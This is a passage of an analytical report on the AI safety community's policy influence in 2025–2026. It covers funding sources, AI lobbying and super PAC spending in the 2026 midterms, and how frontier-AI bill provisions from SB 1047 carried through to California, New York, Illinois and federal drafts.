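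Some donors try to limit their financial ties to AI companies. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors and accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient Giving invests in some AI companies, but by default it and Good Ventures donate the shares to a malaria charity so that they have no financial interest in the policies they fund. Coefficient Giving's main donors also made most of their money outside the AI companies. As long as it remains the largest funder, much of the community has a source of income that a fall in Anthropic's or OpenAI's value would not wipe out. In the model's base case, it would stop being the largest funder in 2028.

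### Government money

Governments are a third source of funding, and they don't depend on any company's share price in the same way. Their safety institutes are still small. The overview of safety funding assumed that a safety researcher at an AI company cost $300,000 to $600,000 a year, including overheads. At those rates, the 136 FTEs McAleese counted at government bodies in 2025 would cost $41 million to $82 million, or 7 to 14% of what philanthropists gave that year. Civil servants earn less than company researchers, but the institutes pay for computing power and outside research, so the true figure could be outside this range.

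Governments also fund research outside the institutes, often together with private donors. The US National Science Foundation planned to spend $20 million on AI safety research in 2023 and 2024, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy. The UK institute's Alignment Project has more than £27 million, and its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised computing power worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That is about $50 million a year, within the estimated range for the government bodies' entire staff cost, so public research programmes can come to depend on AI companies too.

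Philanthropists pay for work that public institutes can't do. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes the American, British and European bodies as small teams that need outside expertise to do their basic duties. Founders Pledge gave $700,000 to two organisations that were helping the European AI Office test whether AI models manipulate people. It also gave $100,000 to a British think tank for polling and press work to defend the UK's safety infrastructure, because it thought political support was weakening and a government could quickly dismantle what had taken years to build.

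Public money can nevertheless fund the enforcement of binding rules, which donations can't. Since August 2026 the European AI Office has been able to enforce such rules on the most advanced models, while the American and British institutes still test models only with the companies' consent. A modest increase in the European office's budget could therefore change companies' behavior more than a much larger grant to an independent laboratory, provided the office can hire people who know what to test for.

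## What do lobbying and election spending show?

Lobbying and election spending, unlike most investment in AI, pay for attempts to influence the people who make policy. They therefore come much closer to passing the earlier test for a denominator, but they don't pass completely, because a company that lobbies on AI also lobbies on taxes, and a super PAC with an interest in AI often runs ads about other issues.

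### What American disclosures cover

An organisation that lobbies the US federal government must file a quarterly report once its spending passes a low threshold. The report lists the issues, the lobbyists and the parts of government they contacted, but it gives only one spending total and doesn't show how much went on AI or which side the organisation took. People who spend less than a fifth of their time lobbying for a client don't have to register. The reports also generally leave out research, advertising aimed at the public and lobbying of state governments.

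Super PACs must tell the Federal Election Commission who gave them money and what they spent for or against each candidate. Nonprofit advocacy groups usually don't have to name their donors, and when one gives to a super PAC, the super PAC may report only the nonprofit's name. Election totals mostly exclude ads that promote a policy without urging a vote. State elections have separate rules, and *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026) found that AI groups on both sides were also trying to influence some of those races.

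### Lobbying

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 22% more than in the previous quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any big technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). That was almost the same as the $5.8 million Axios reported for a year earlier in *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Meta's total also includes lobbying on privacy, trade, digital taxes and social media moderation.

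POGO's figures are hard to reconcile with others. The 22% rise to $7.5 million that POGO reports implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) lists $1.97 million for Anthropic, $1.25 million for Nvidia and $1.2 million for OpenAI in that quarter, a total of $4.42 million. POGO may have included fees reported by outside lobbying firms, which would count some money twice because companies' own reports normally include those fees too. Comparing the $7.5 million with the $4.42 million would give a rise of 70% instead of 22%.

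Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* has the best available total for all AI lobbying. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter, 38% more than a year before.

Published rankings of this spending concentrate on companies. They rarely include safety groups that lobby Congress, such as Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode, and nobody seems to publish a running total for such groups. A rough ceiling can be estimated from McAleese's 2025 list, which gives 79 FTEs worldwide at organisations labelled "advocacy". If all of them had lobbied Washington full-time at a cost of $200,000 each, the total would have been $15.8 million, or 11% of the combined total. Many of them work in other countries or do other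 things, so the community's true share of AI lobbying was probably well below 11%.

Counting all of Anthropic's 2025 lobbying spending as the community's would raise the upper limit on this share only from 11% to about 13%. The company spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), so its 2025 total was below about $3.6 million.

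Most of Anthropic's lobbying may not be safety lobbying. Axios lists AI safety standards among the topics Anthropic lobbies on, along with export controls and cybersecurity, and Stan adds copyright, cloud computing and defence procurement. Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* reports that the company spent $210,000 in 2023. It spent more than nine times that amount in a single quarter of 2026. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) connects part of this growth to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over how the military may use its models. Anthropic would need lobbyists for that dispute whether or not it wanted safety laws, so its growing budget isn't evidence of growing safety lobbying.

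The other side's lobbying total also includes work on issues other than AI. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) reports that 11 technology companies and their trade associations spent $20 million in the first quarter of 2026, and that six of the companies hired 307 lobbyists. Much of that effort concerned children's safety on social media. Large companies can quickly move their permanent lobbying staff to an AI bill, so their totals are a better guide to the resources they could devote to one than to what they have already spent.

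### The two camps and their donors

Leading the Future, the first big AI super PAC, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in funding and pledges. It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million together. It runs one super PAC for Democrats, Think Big, and another for Republicans, American Mission.

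Public First launched a few months later to oppose it, with a similar pair of super PACs called Jobs and Democracy and Defending Our Values. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups active in AI politics, reports that Anthropic has given $40 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action. Anthropic barred the use of these gifts in candidates' elections. Dario Amodei gave $1 million to the network's super PAC side, which can spend it on elections, and several Anthropic researchers also gave. The restriction on Anthropic's gifts has a limited effect, because the nonprofit can spend them on policy ads and use other donors' money for elections.

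Guardrails Alliance, the third large group, mainly attacks candidates backed by the AI industry. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that it had raised $11.7 million for its super PAC and nonprofit by October. Curi calls it an AI safety group, but Gage classes it as populist because it draws on teachers' unions as well as technology workers and objects mainly to who controls AI. If Gage is right, Guardrails Alliance is an ally of the AI safety community rather than part of it, and both the narrow and wide counts should exclude its money.

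### Totals that overlap

Several totals circulated before and after the election, and they measure money at different stages:

| Total | What it covers | Date (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| More than $180m | Gifts from AI developers, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits | 29 September |
| $107m | Money that AI-focused PACs had raised | 16 August |
| $79m | Spending by AI super PACs of both camps on federal races | 3 November |
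| $72.3m | The same kind of spending, from another tracker | 6 November |
| $48m | Spending by safety groups and individual donors | 14 October |

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) gives the largest figure and treats Anthropic and OpenAI as parts of one industry. The $79 million comes from White's *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026), and the $48 million from Curi. Adding the three would give $307 million, far more than anyone spent.

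For example, when Andreessen gave Leading the Future $25 million, the money counted toward both total gifts and total funds raised. If the super PAC then spent $8 million of it against a candidate, that $8 million would also count toward total spending, and adding the three totals would turn $25 million into $58 million. White's tracker, *Tech Influence Watch*, warns readers that its figures for donations, funds held and spending show the same money at three stages.

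Most of the $48 million is probably included in the $79 million, because safety-minded super PACs are among the AI super PACs. But Curi also counts donations from individuals, such as researchers at OpenAI and Redwood Research, and some of these go directly to candidates rather than through a super PAC. Subtracting $48 million from $79 million would therefore underestimate the industry's spending.

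Gifts and spending also give opposite impressions of which side had more money. If the $180 million includes both of Anthropic's gifts, the company supplied about 22% of it. Yet super PACs that favour regulation did most of the spending on candidates. One reason is that Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million unspent. Brockman also withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI. The safety side also had donors outside the AI companies, whom the Campaign Legal Center's total leaves out.

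### The community's share of election spending

Gage splits the $72.3 million into $27.9 million from super PACs that favour light regulation and $44.4 million (61%) from those that favour more. White's figures suggest a similar split. Leading the Future's two arms had spent $31.9 million by October, which is 40% of the $79 million that all AI super PACs had spent by election day, so the pro-regulation side accounted for at most 60%.

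Anthropic-linked money is harder to remove because no published total separates it. Removing Amodei's $1 million makes almost no difference. The strictest approach is to remove the whole Public First network, because it might never have reached this size without Anthropic and its staff. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis for The Intercept, found that Public First and Leading the Future together spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Leading the Future probably spent $18 million to $32 million of that, depending on which tracker is right and how much of its total went to the general election. That leaves $19 million to $33 million for Public First.

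| How the money is counted | Pro-regulation side | Industry side | Pro-regulation share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI super PACs | $44.4m | $27.9m | 61% |
| Without Amodei's $1m | $43.4m | $27.9m | 61% |
| Without the Public First network | $11m–25m | $27.9m | 29–48% |
| All AI super PACs, plus Leading the Future's unspent $20m | $44.4m | $47.9m | 48% |

The community's apparent majority thus depends on Public First. Even the third row is too high for a narrow count, because it still includes Guardrails Alliance and a second populist group, Tomorrow Together. The rest of that row includes You Can Push Back, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, and Dream NYC, whose donors include staff of Anthropic and OpenAI. Independent safety organisations and their usual donors may have supplied only a small fraction of the total.

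The last row includes Leading the Future's reserves because a candidate deciding whether to sponsor an AI bill has to consider what the network might spend next time. The row is unfair to the pro-regulation groups because it leaves out any money they had left.

There are no earlier shares to compare these with, because the big AI super PACs didn't exist in the 2024 election. The community's share of lobbying spending was probably below a tenth, even with Anthropic included, but in elections the side that favoured regulation outspent its opponents by about $16 million. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a group that campaigns for safeguards, told POGO in October that "all of the money" was against regulation, which was roughly true of lobbying but not of super PACs.

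### New York's 12th District

The two networks' biggest fight was over the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District, which covers part of Manhattan. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state assembly member who had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on advanced AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026). Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

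Those two figures add up to $23.1 million, but Sledge gives $21.3 million for the same two networks. If Leading the Future spent $8.1 million, Sledge's total implies that Public First spent $13.2 million. That is more plausible than $15 million, because White's tracker shows that Public First's Democratic arm had spent $15.5 million on all its races by October. Spending $15 million on Bores would have left only $500,000 for all the other Democrats it supported. The $15 million may include spending by allied groups.

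A broader spending total supports this explanation. White reports that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together spent $105.6 million on three races: New York's 12th District and the Senate races in Ohio and Nebraska. Ohio accounted for $64.2 million and Nebraska for about $14 million, which leaves roughly $27 million for New York. Groups outside the two networks therefore spent around $6 million on the New York race.

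Public First accounted for 62% of the two networks' spending by Sledge's total and 65% by Stan's. If a candidate's chance of winning equalled that share, Bores would have lost more than a third of the time, so his defeat is weak evidence about whether spending helps candidates win. The race also depended on more than the two networks' money, since candidates raise their own funds and voters already knew some of them. Public First may also have spent more because its candidate was under attack or behind.

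The community's loss looks smaller when measured by policy positions instead of votes. On the earlier scale, where 100 is the strictest regulation, Bores might stand at 90 and Lasher at 80. If Public First's money raised Bores's chance of winning by ten percentage points, it moved the expected position of the seat by one point. If Lasher had stood at 20, the same increase would have moved it by seven. By this measure, the community kept most of what it wanted despite losing the race, and it spent about a third of its side's election money on a contest where it had little to lose on policy.

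That calculation treats a member of Congress as a single vote. Hall and Deardorff's account of lobbying suggests a larger loss, because Bores had already co-written one AI law and might have put far more work into the next than a typical supporter would. Lasher may do the same, but campaign statements are weak evidence of how someone will use their time in office.

Both networks were also trying to influence other politicians. Leading the Future attacked the author of an AI law partly to deter others from writing one. Jacob Eliosoff, an investor who donated to the other side, told Curi that he stepped in because he feared politicians would keep quiet if a rich and ruthless group might go after them. If Public First's spending reassured such politicians, it could have been worthwhile even though Bores lost. Election results can't show whether it did, but a change in how many legislators sponsor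 AI bills would be evidence.

After New York, the AI networks became more cautious. According to Sledge, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Sledge thinks the PACs had realised how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. The pro-regulation side's share was therefore large partly because its opponents pulled back, and money alone might not have made them do so.

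### The November results

Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, and the candidates Leading the Future supported lost all three of the competitive general-election races it entered: the Senate race in South Carolina and the House races in Montana's 1st District and North Carolina's 1st. The most expensive was in South Carolina, where Annie Andrews defeated the Republican it supported, Darline Graham, whom she called "Data Center Darline." Estimates of the AI money supporting Graham range from $3.2 million in federal filings to $4.8 million in press reports. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives a figure of nearly $4.1 million, including the primary runoff.

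Four Democrats whom Public First supported won, including Manny Rutinel, who defeated a sitting Republican in Colorado, and Scott Wiener in California. Of the five Republicans it supported, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together targeted ten candidates, all of whom lost. Both groups targeted Republican Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so he counts twice in their combined total of 11 defeats.

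Win rates like these are easy to inflate by backing favourites. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC network advertised a success rate of about 92%. It had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. A small donation to someone who would win anyway may buy goodwill, but it doesn't change who holds the seat. Safe bets made up 61% of all the races in which AI and cryptocurrency super PACs spent money, but received only 18% of the dollars.

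Sorting the most prominent AI-backed candidates by party shows another problem with comparing the camps. The table also includes Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative pro-AI group that supported Republican Senate candidates in Maine, Michigan, Iowa and Kansas.

| Supported by | Democrats who won | Republicans who won |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Alliance for a Better Future | none supported | 0 of 4 |
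| Public First | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| **Total** | **5 of 5** | **1 of 12** |

Public First won five of its nine races and the two industry groups won one of eight, but the table suggests that a candidate's party was a much better predictor of the result than the source of their AI money. Every Democrat won, whichever side paid for the ads, and nearly every Republican lost. In Florida's 25th District, where the networks supported opposing candidates, Leading the Future's Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, beat Public First's Republican, Scott Singer. The table leaves out dozens of less prominent races, many of them in safe seats, so it can't show that AI money had no effect anywhere.

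The populist groups' record has the same weakness. Nine of their ten targets were Republicans, in a year when Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that swing. The tenth target, Jimmy Gomez of California's 34th District, was a Democrat, so the swing can't explain his defeat. Curi reported in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (2026) that the group had chosen to attack AI-backed candidates of both parties in competitive districts. Gomez's defeat is only weak evidence that the spending worked, because a sitting member of Congress can lose for many local reasons.

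### Public opinion or money?

Many observers think public anger about AI mattered more than anything the super PACs did. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) partly attributes the Democrats' victories to opposition to data centres. The clearest evidence of that opposition comes from local ballots without party labels, where voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 measures, some in conservative places. In an NBC exit poll cited by Gage, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. In *A generative election*, Merchant (2026) quotes a Semafor report that Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran ads against technology companies or data centres.

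This evidence is strong on data centres and weaker on candidates. If voters had chosen mainly on AI, the Republicans supported by Public First should have done better than other Republicans, but most of them also lost. Some voters may have blamed the whole party for the Trump administration's support of the AI industry, so that a single Republican's views on AI made little difference. South Carolina looks like the best evidence that public opinion on AI affected a result, because Andrews campaigned partly on data centres. But Democrats also won Senate seats in Kansas, where AI groups spent only $81,000, and in Texas, where the tracked technology money came from cryptocurrency. A general swing against Republicans would explain all three results even if AI had no effect.

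A better test would compare each candidate backed by AI money with similar candidates who received none, in districts with similar voting histories. If Republicans supported by Leading the Future did worse than other Republicans, its support may have hurt them. If they did about the same, neither the money nor the backlash had much effect on those races. The comparison would still have to account for the fact that the super PACs choose candidates partly on their chances of winning.

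The ads' content makes it even harder to treat these results as votes on AI policy. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", while another called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". Voters persuaded by such ads were responding to party loyalties. The winner knows who paid for the ad and may feel grateful, but has no mandate from voters on AI.

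Public opinion can also affect spending. Hostility from the public made it risky to accept industry support, which gave Leading the Future a reason to hold back and increased the other side's share of spending. But for the AI safety community, this anger is partly what Barry called luck, because it would exist without the community. It is also more about electricity bills, jobs and local construction than about losing control of AI systems, so a legislator can address much of it by restricting data centres, without passing any rule on how companies test their models.

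The results may have weakened the community's position with Republicans, since most of the Republicans Public First supported won't be in Congress. Leading the Future points out that an AI law needs 60 votes in the Senate, which usually means support from both parties, and Public First built its Republican arm for that reason. Guardrails Alliance says it wants to make AI money politically toxic. If it succeeds, candidates may refuse help from Public First too, since that network also depends on people who made their money in AI.

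## How much of the community's text ends up in law?

Laws are public, so researchers can compare them with what a group asked for. They can use a computer to match the wording of two documents, or they can follow particular provisions, such as a duty to report accidents, from one bill to the next. Matching can cover thousands of bills. Following provisions is slower, but it picks up rules that legislators have reworded.

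### Matching sentences

Advocacy groups and companies often write model bills for legislators to adapt. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit et al., 2025) measured how often three of these model bills turned up in 1,804 AI bills introduced in Congress and state legislatures between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. The study was a joint project of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University. One model bill came from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, and another reportedly came from Workday, which sells human resources software. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that drafts state laws, wrote the third.

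The researchers split every text into sentences and ignored those with fewer than ten words. They then scored pairs of sentences by how many characters someone would have to delete and insert to turn one into the other. If the two sentences have a and b characters and the conversion takes d deletions and insertions, the basic score is

similarity = 1 − d / (a + b).

Pham and colleagues used a variant that looks for the best match to the shorter sentence inside the longer one, so it still finds a borrowed sentence when a legislator has added words at either end. They called a bill "highly similar" to a template if at least ten of the template's sentences scored 80% or more against it.

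Two sentences can score well and still set different rules. If "A developer shall report a safety incident to the state within 72 hours" is changed to end in "15 days", a company gets five times as long to report. But converting one sentence into the other takes only 11 deletions and insertions, and the sentences have 141 characters between them, so their basic score is 92%.

The matches were few:

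| Model bill | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to mid-April) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

At most 25 of the 1,804 bills, or 1.4%, closely resembled any of the templates. Five of the Lawyers' Committee's matches were in Congress, while the other two templates matched only state bills. The closest match was the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, a Senate bill that follows the Lawyers' Committee's template almost sentence by sentence but leaves out its section on data security. Pham and colleagues suggest that press coverage and opposition in 2024 may partly explain why Workday's matches fell from five to one. The 2025 figure covers only a few months, but that probably doesn't fully explain the drop, because the Lawyers' Committee had its best result in the same period.

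The dates show why a match doesn't prove copying. The Lawyers' Committee released its template in December 2023, yet four bills from that year match it. The study used each bill's latest version, so legislators may have added the template's wording in later revisions. The template's drafters may have taken wording from the bills, or both may have used an older text. ALEC finalised its template in August 2024, when most state legislatures had finished for the year, so the same doubt applies to its two matches from 2024.

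None of the three templates came from an AI safety group. A researcher could apply the same method to the community by searching later bills for sentences from a bill that safety groups sponsored. The search would probably find few matches in other states. *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a 2026 conference paper on more than 600 state AI bills, found that copying between states was rare and mostly involved definitions, while bills within one state often repeated each other. A legislator who reintroduces last year's failed bill creates a near-perfect match without persuading anyone new, so counting the states where a text appears would be more informative than counting bills.

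A borrowed definition can still have large effects, because it determines which companies and dangers a law covers. The California and Illinois laws on advanced AI both define catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A draft federal bill from June 2026 uses the same phrase and thresholds.

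### What matching misses

A legislator can keep a group's idea but rewrite its sentences. Journalists at The Record, a cybersecurity news site, had found six state bills that resembled Workday's template. Pham and colleagues' program confirmed most of them, but Connecticut's SB 2 wasn't similar enough to meet the program's threshold. The program also found a bill in Oklahoma that the journalists had not listed.

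The ten-sentence minimum is a particular problem for measuring a small community. If a safety group persuades a bill's author to add one paragraph requiring independent audits, it may have changed the most important part of the bill with far fewer than ten sentences. Lowering the minimum would catch more of these cases, but it would also catch stock legal phrases that appear in hundreds of unrelated bills. Pham and colleagues also trimmed the 245 bills of more than 5,000 words to the passages around AI keywords, which kept 23% of their text on average, so the program could not detect borrowed sentences elsewhere in those bills.

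Two texts can also match because they share a source. The state laws on advanced AI apply to models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), traces this number to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. A safety group's memo and a state law could both contain that number without either having influenced the other.

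Sometimes the community helped to write the common source. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, 2025) supplied many of the ideas in California's law. Academics and policy experts wrote the report, but Yoshua Bengio and a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI were among those who commented on the draft. If their comments changed the report, they influenced the law in a way that comparing it with a safety group's own publications would not reveal.

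Matching finished texts also misses what legislators deleted, such as the audit clauses that New York and California dropped. And the ACLU and Brown study counted introduced bills, most of which never become law. A group could get its entire text into a bill every year without changing the law, although a failed bill could still influence the next one.

### From SB 1047 to the Illinois law

The best record of the community's legislative work is a series of four state bills on "frontier" AI, meaning the most advanced models. In California, a bill's "author" is a legislator, and its "sponsors" are outside groups that back it and often help draft it. State Senator Scott Wiener authored SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. Its sponsors, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice (now Encode AI) and Economic Security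 California Action. The first two are safety groups. The third campaigns on economic policy and was strongly interested in the bill's plan for a public computing cluster.

SB 1047 would have controlled what companies could do as well as what they had to disclose. According to Tech Policy Press, the original bill required developers to test their most powerful models before release and make a "positive safety determination" that a model lacked hazardous capabilities. Developers would have needed a way to shut a model down completely, and companies that rented out computing power would have had to check who their customers were. PYMNTS reports that the state's attorney general could have held developers liable if their systems caused harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing among other things that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones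 it covered.

Newsom then convened the working group that wrote the California report. In July 2025 Wiener rewrote another bill, SB 53, to follow the report's advice. Encode AI sponsored it together with Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, another safety group (Encode AI, 2025). An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) calls the bill a "very light-touch approach" and lists 13 ways legislators had narrowed it to answer opponents' concerns, including removing independent audits. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) likewise reports that technology industry lobbying weakened the bill. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025.

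New York's RAISE Act began as a stronger bill, introduced by Assembly member Alex Bores. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The bill had also included an audit requirement, but *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says it was dropped during months of negotiation in which industry had heavy influence. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and the state then overhauled it to bring it closer to California's law.

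Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's own version, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as closely mirroring the California and New York laws, but Illinois kept the audits. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor checks whether the company did what its own published safety plan promised, so a company with a weak plan could pass. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

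The table follows eight provisions of SB 1047 through the three later laws.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act (New York, final text) | SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audits | Yes | No | No | Yes |
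| Ban on releasing the most dangerous models | Yes | No | No | No |
| Liability for harm | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Duties on computing providers | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Total** | **8** | **3** | **2** | **4** |

A safety framework is a document in which a company explains how it will find and reduce catastrophic risks. Half of the provisions became law in at least one state, and all of these require companies to disclose something or let others check on them. The four that failed everywhere would have stopped a company from releasing a model, made it pay for harm, or extended duties to its suppliers. CSIS similarly found that the most burdensome approaches failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law.

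That resemblance makes it harder to credit the community. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers had already promised to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic published its own proposal for a transparency law while legislators were debating the state bills, and it supported SB 53. Even *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the free-market think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Legislators might have required developers to publish frameworks without much pressure from safety groups.

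Audits are better evidence of influence, because the industry fought them. Legislators removed them from the California and New York bills, and NYU Stern reports that Illinois passed them against fierce lobbying by the technology industry. But Anthropic and OpenAI did not join that opposition. The Illinois House approved the bill unanimously and the Senate nearly so, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. These votes suggest that no single group's lobbying decided whether the bill passed, though one group could still have kept the audit clause in. Process tracing might show whether one did. Official records in New York and Illinois list only legislators as a bill's sponsors, so they don't show which outside groups supplied the wording.

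The three laws are an exception to the finding that states rarely copy each other. Dunne (2026) writes in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* that they appear to be "an intentionally coordinated set". CSIS also found that key state lawmakers had coordinated their efforts, and that many of the same civil society groups, some funded by the same philanthropists, worked on both the state bills and Europe's code of practice for AI models. Coordination like this lets a small community get more from its policy staff, because drafting a clause for a second state takes much less work than drafting it for the first.

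Some of the shared text helps developers. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three laws let a company meet certain state duties by following substantially equivalent federal standards. A matching program would find this clause in all three states, but it wouldn't show whether safety groups, companies or the legislators' own staff wanted it.

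Even specialists disagree about what the laws contain. Levi and colleagues say that Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while CSIS says 15 days. The 72-hour figure is more likely to be right, since Levi and colleagues were describing the signed law and CSIS's analysis ended in June. For New York, Levi and colleagues put the threshold for catastrophic risk at 100 people and CSIS puts it at 50. CSIS is probably right about this one, because its figure reflects the state's later amendments. Anyone scoring these laws has to check the final text, because supporters and opponents of the bills may have been fighting over these numbers.

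### Scoring SB 53

Preference attainment compares what a group asked for with what it got. SB 53 is a good case for this method because the sponsors and the deleted provisions are on record. The scores below take the sponsors' request to be the version that the Assembly's privacy committee first approved. A provision earns one point if it survived intact and half a point if legislators weakened it.

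| Earlier version | Final version | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Still required of large developers | 1 |
| Incident reports | Some kinds of incident count only if they cause actual harm | ½ |
| Whistleblower protection | No longer covers contractors | ½ |
| Public information about risks from models a company uses internally | Confidential summaries for the state | ½ |
| Fines of up to $10 million | Up to $1 million | ½ |
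| Strictest duties begin at $100 million in annual revenue | They begin at $500 million | ½ |
| Independent audits from 2030 | None | 0 |
| Attorney general can adjust which developers the law covers | A state department can only recommend changes | 0 |
| **Total** | | **3½ of 8** |

The sponsors got 44% of what they asked for. If California would otherwise have had no law, they gained 3½ points and opponents who wanted no law lost the same number. But those opponents also removed 4½ points from the earlier version, so both sides could truthfully claim to have won something.

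The percentage depends on judgements that the table doesn't show. The sponsors got 35% if independent audits count three times as much as any other provision, and 55% if the safety framework does. The sponsors may also have asked for less than they wanted, because Newsom had vetoed their previous bill, SB 1047. Adding the four provisions of that bill that SB 53 left out (the ban on dangerous releases, liability, shutdown and duties on computing providers) lowers the score to 3½ out of 12, or 29%.

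The score also doesn't separate influence from luck. Labour groups, Anthropic and safety groups all supported the bill, and the governor's own experts had recommended much of its content. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) credits a campaign of several years led by Wiener and the three sponsors. As a sponsor, the group has an interest in saying so, but the sequence of events gives the claim some support. Newsom commissioned the experts' report after vetoing SB 1047, and Wiener based SB 53 on it, so without the failed bill California might not have had a report to turn into law. By that reasoning, the groups behind SB 1047 deserve some credit for SB 53 even where its text came from others.

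### The federal drafts and the coalition letter

In June 2026, House members from both parties published a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would require large developers to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). For three years, it would also override state laws on how companies develop AI models, but states could still regulate how people use them. The office of Representative Lori Trahan, one of the draft's two lead authors, said the bill would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois laws and create national standards for transparency, audits and whistleblower protection.

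By September, senators were discussing a stronger bill, according to a Reuters report summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text and were still arguing about who would run the safety tests.

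In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations demanded that the government set binding safety standards for advanced AI instead of letting companies set their own. They also demanded mandatory audits by independent experts and that federal law serve as a minimum, so that states could keep or pass stronger rules.

The next table shows how well the two drafts meet these demands, with one point for each demand met and half a point for each partly met. The first column of scores is for the reversion point, which is what the groups would have if Congress did nothing.

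| Demand | No federal law | June House draft | September Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government sets binding standards | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mandatory independent audits | ½ | ½ | 0 to 1 |
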